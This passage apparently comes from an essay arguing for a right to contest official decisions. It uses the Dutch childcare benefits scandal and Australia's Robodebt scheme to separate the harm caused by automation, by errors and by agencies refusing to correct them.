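The harm in both countries was sometimes far above any plausible threshold for a serious interference with someone's mind. Both inquiries relied on testimony and individual histories, which leave no serious doubt that the harm was real. But neither inquiry compared the victims with similar people who had received a correct demand, or a mistaken one that an official quickly withdrew, so we can't determine from them exactly how much of the harm came from each cause.

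Automation can't be the whole explanation, because Dutch officials did comparable damage with much less of it. In Australia, it let the government repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times without hiring more staff. It also removed the staff who might have phoned an employer and discovered that there was no debt.

The mistakes mattered, since an accurate system would not have harmed most of the victims. But a wrong demand usually causes only brief distress if an official withdraws it within a week. These demands lasted for months or years because the agencies kept insisting on them after people had explained what was wrong. I think this refusal to respond did much to turn ordinary administrative errors into serious psychological harm, although the records are not enough to measure its effect.

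If that is right, the two scandals are the best evidence the argument from psychological integrity has for a right to contest. They provide little evidence for a right that applies only to automated decisions, or for one that is satisfied once a human has looked at the file, because the Dutch parents needed an official or a judge who was willing to question the rule.

The Australian claimants who won at the tribunal found someone who would listen, but that person could cancel only those claimants' debts. If the tribunal had published its rulings in 2017, and the law had required the department to apply them to everyone in the same position, people who never appealed would also have benefited, and the department would not have sent many of its later demands.
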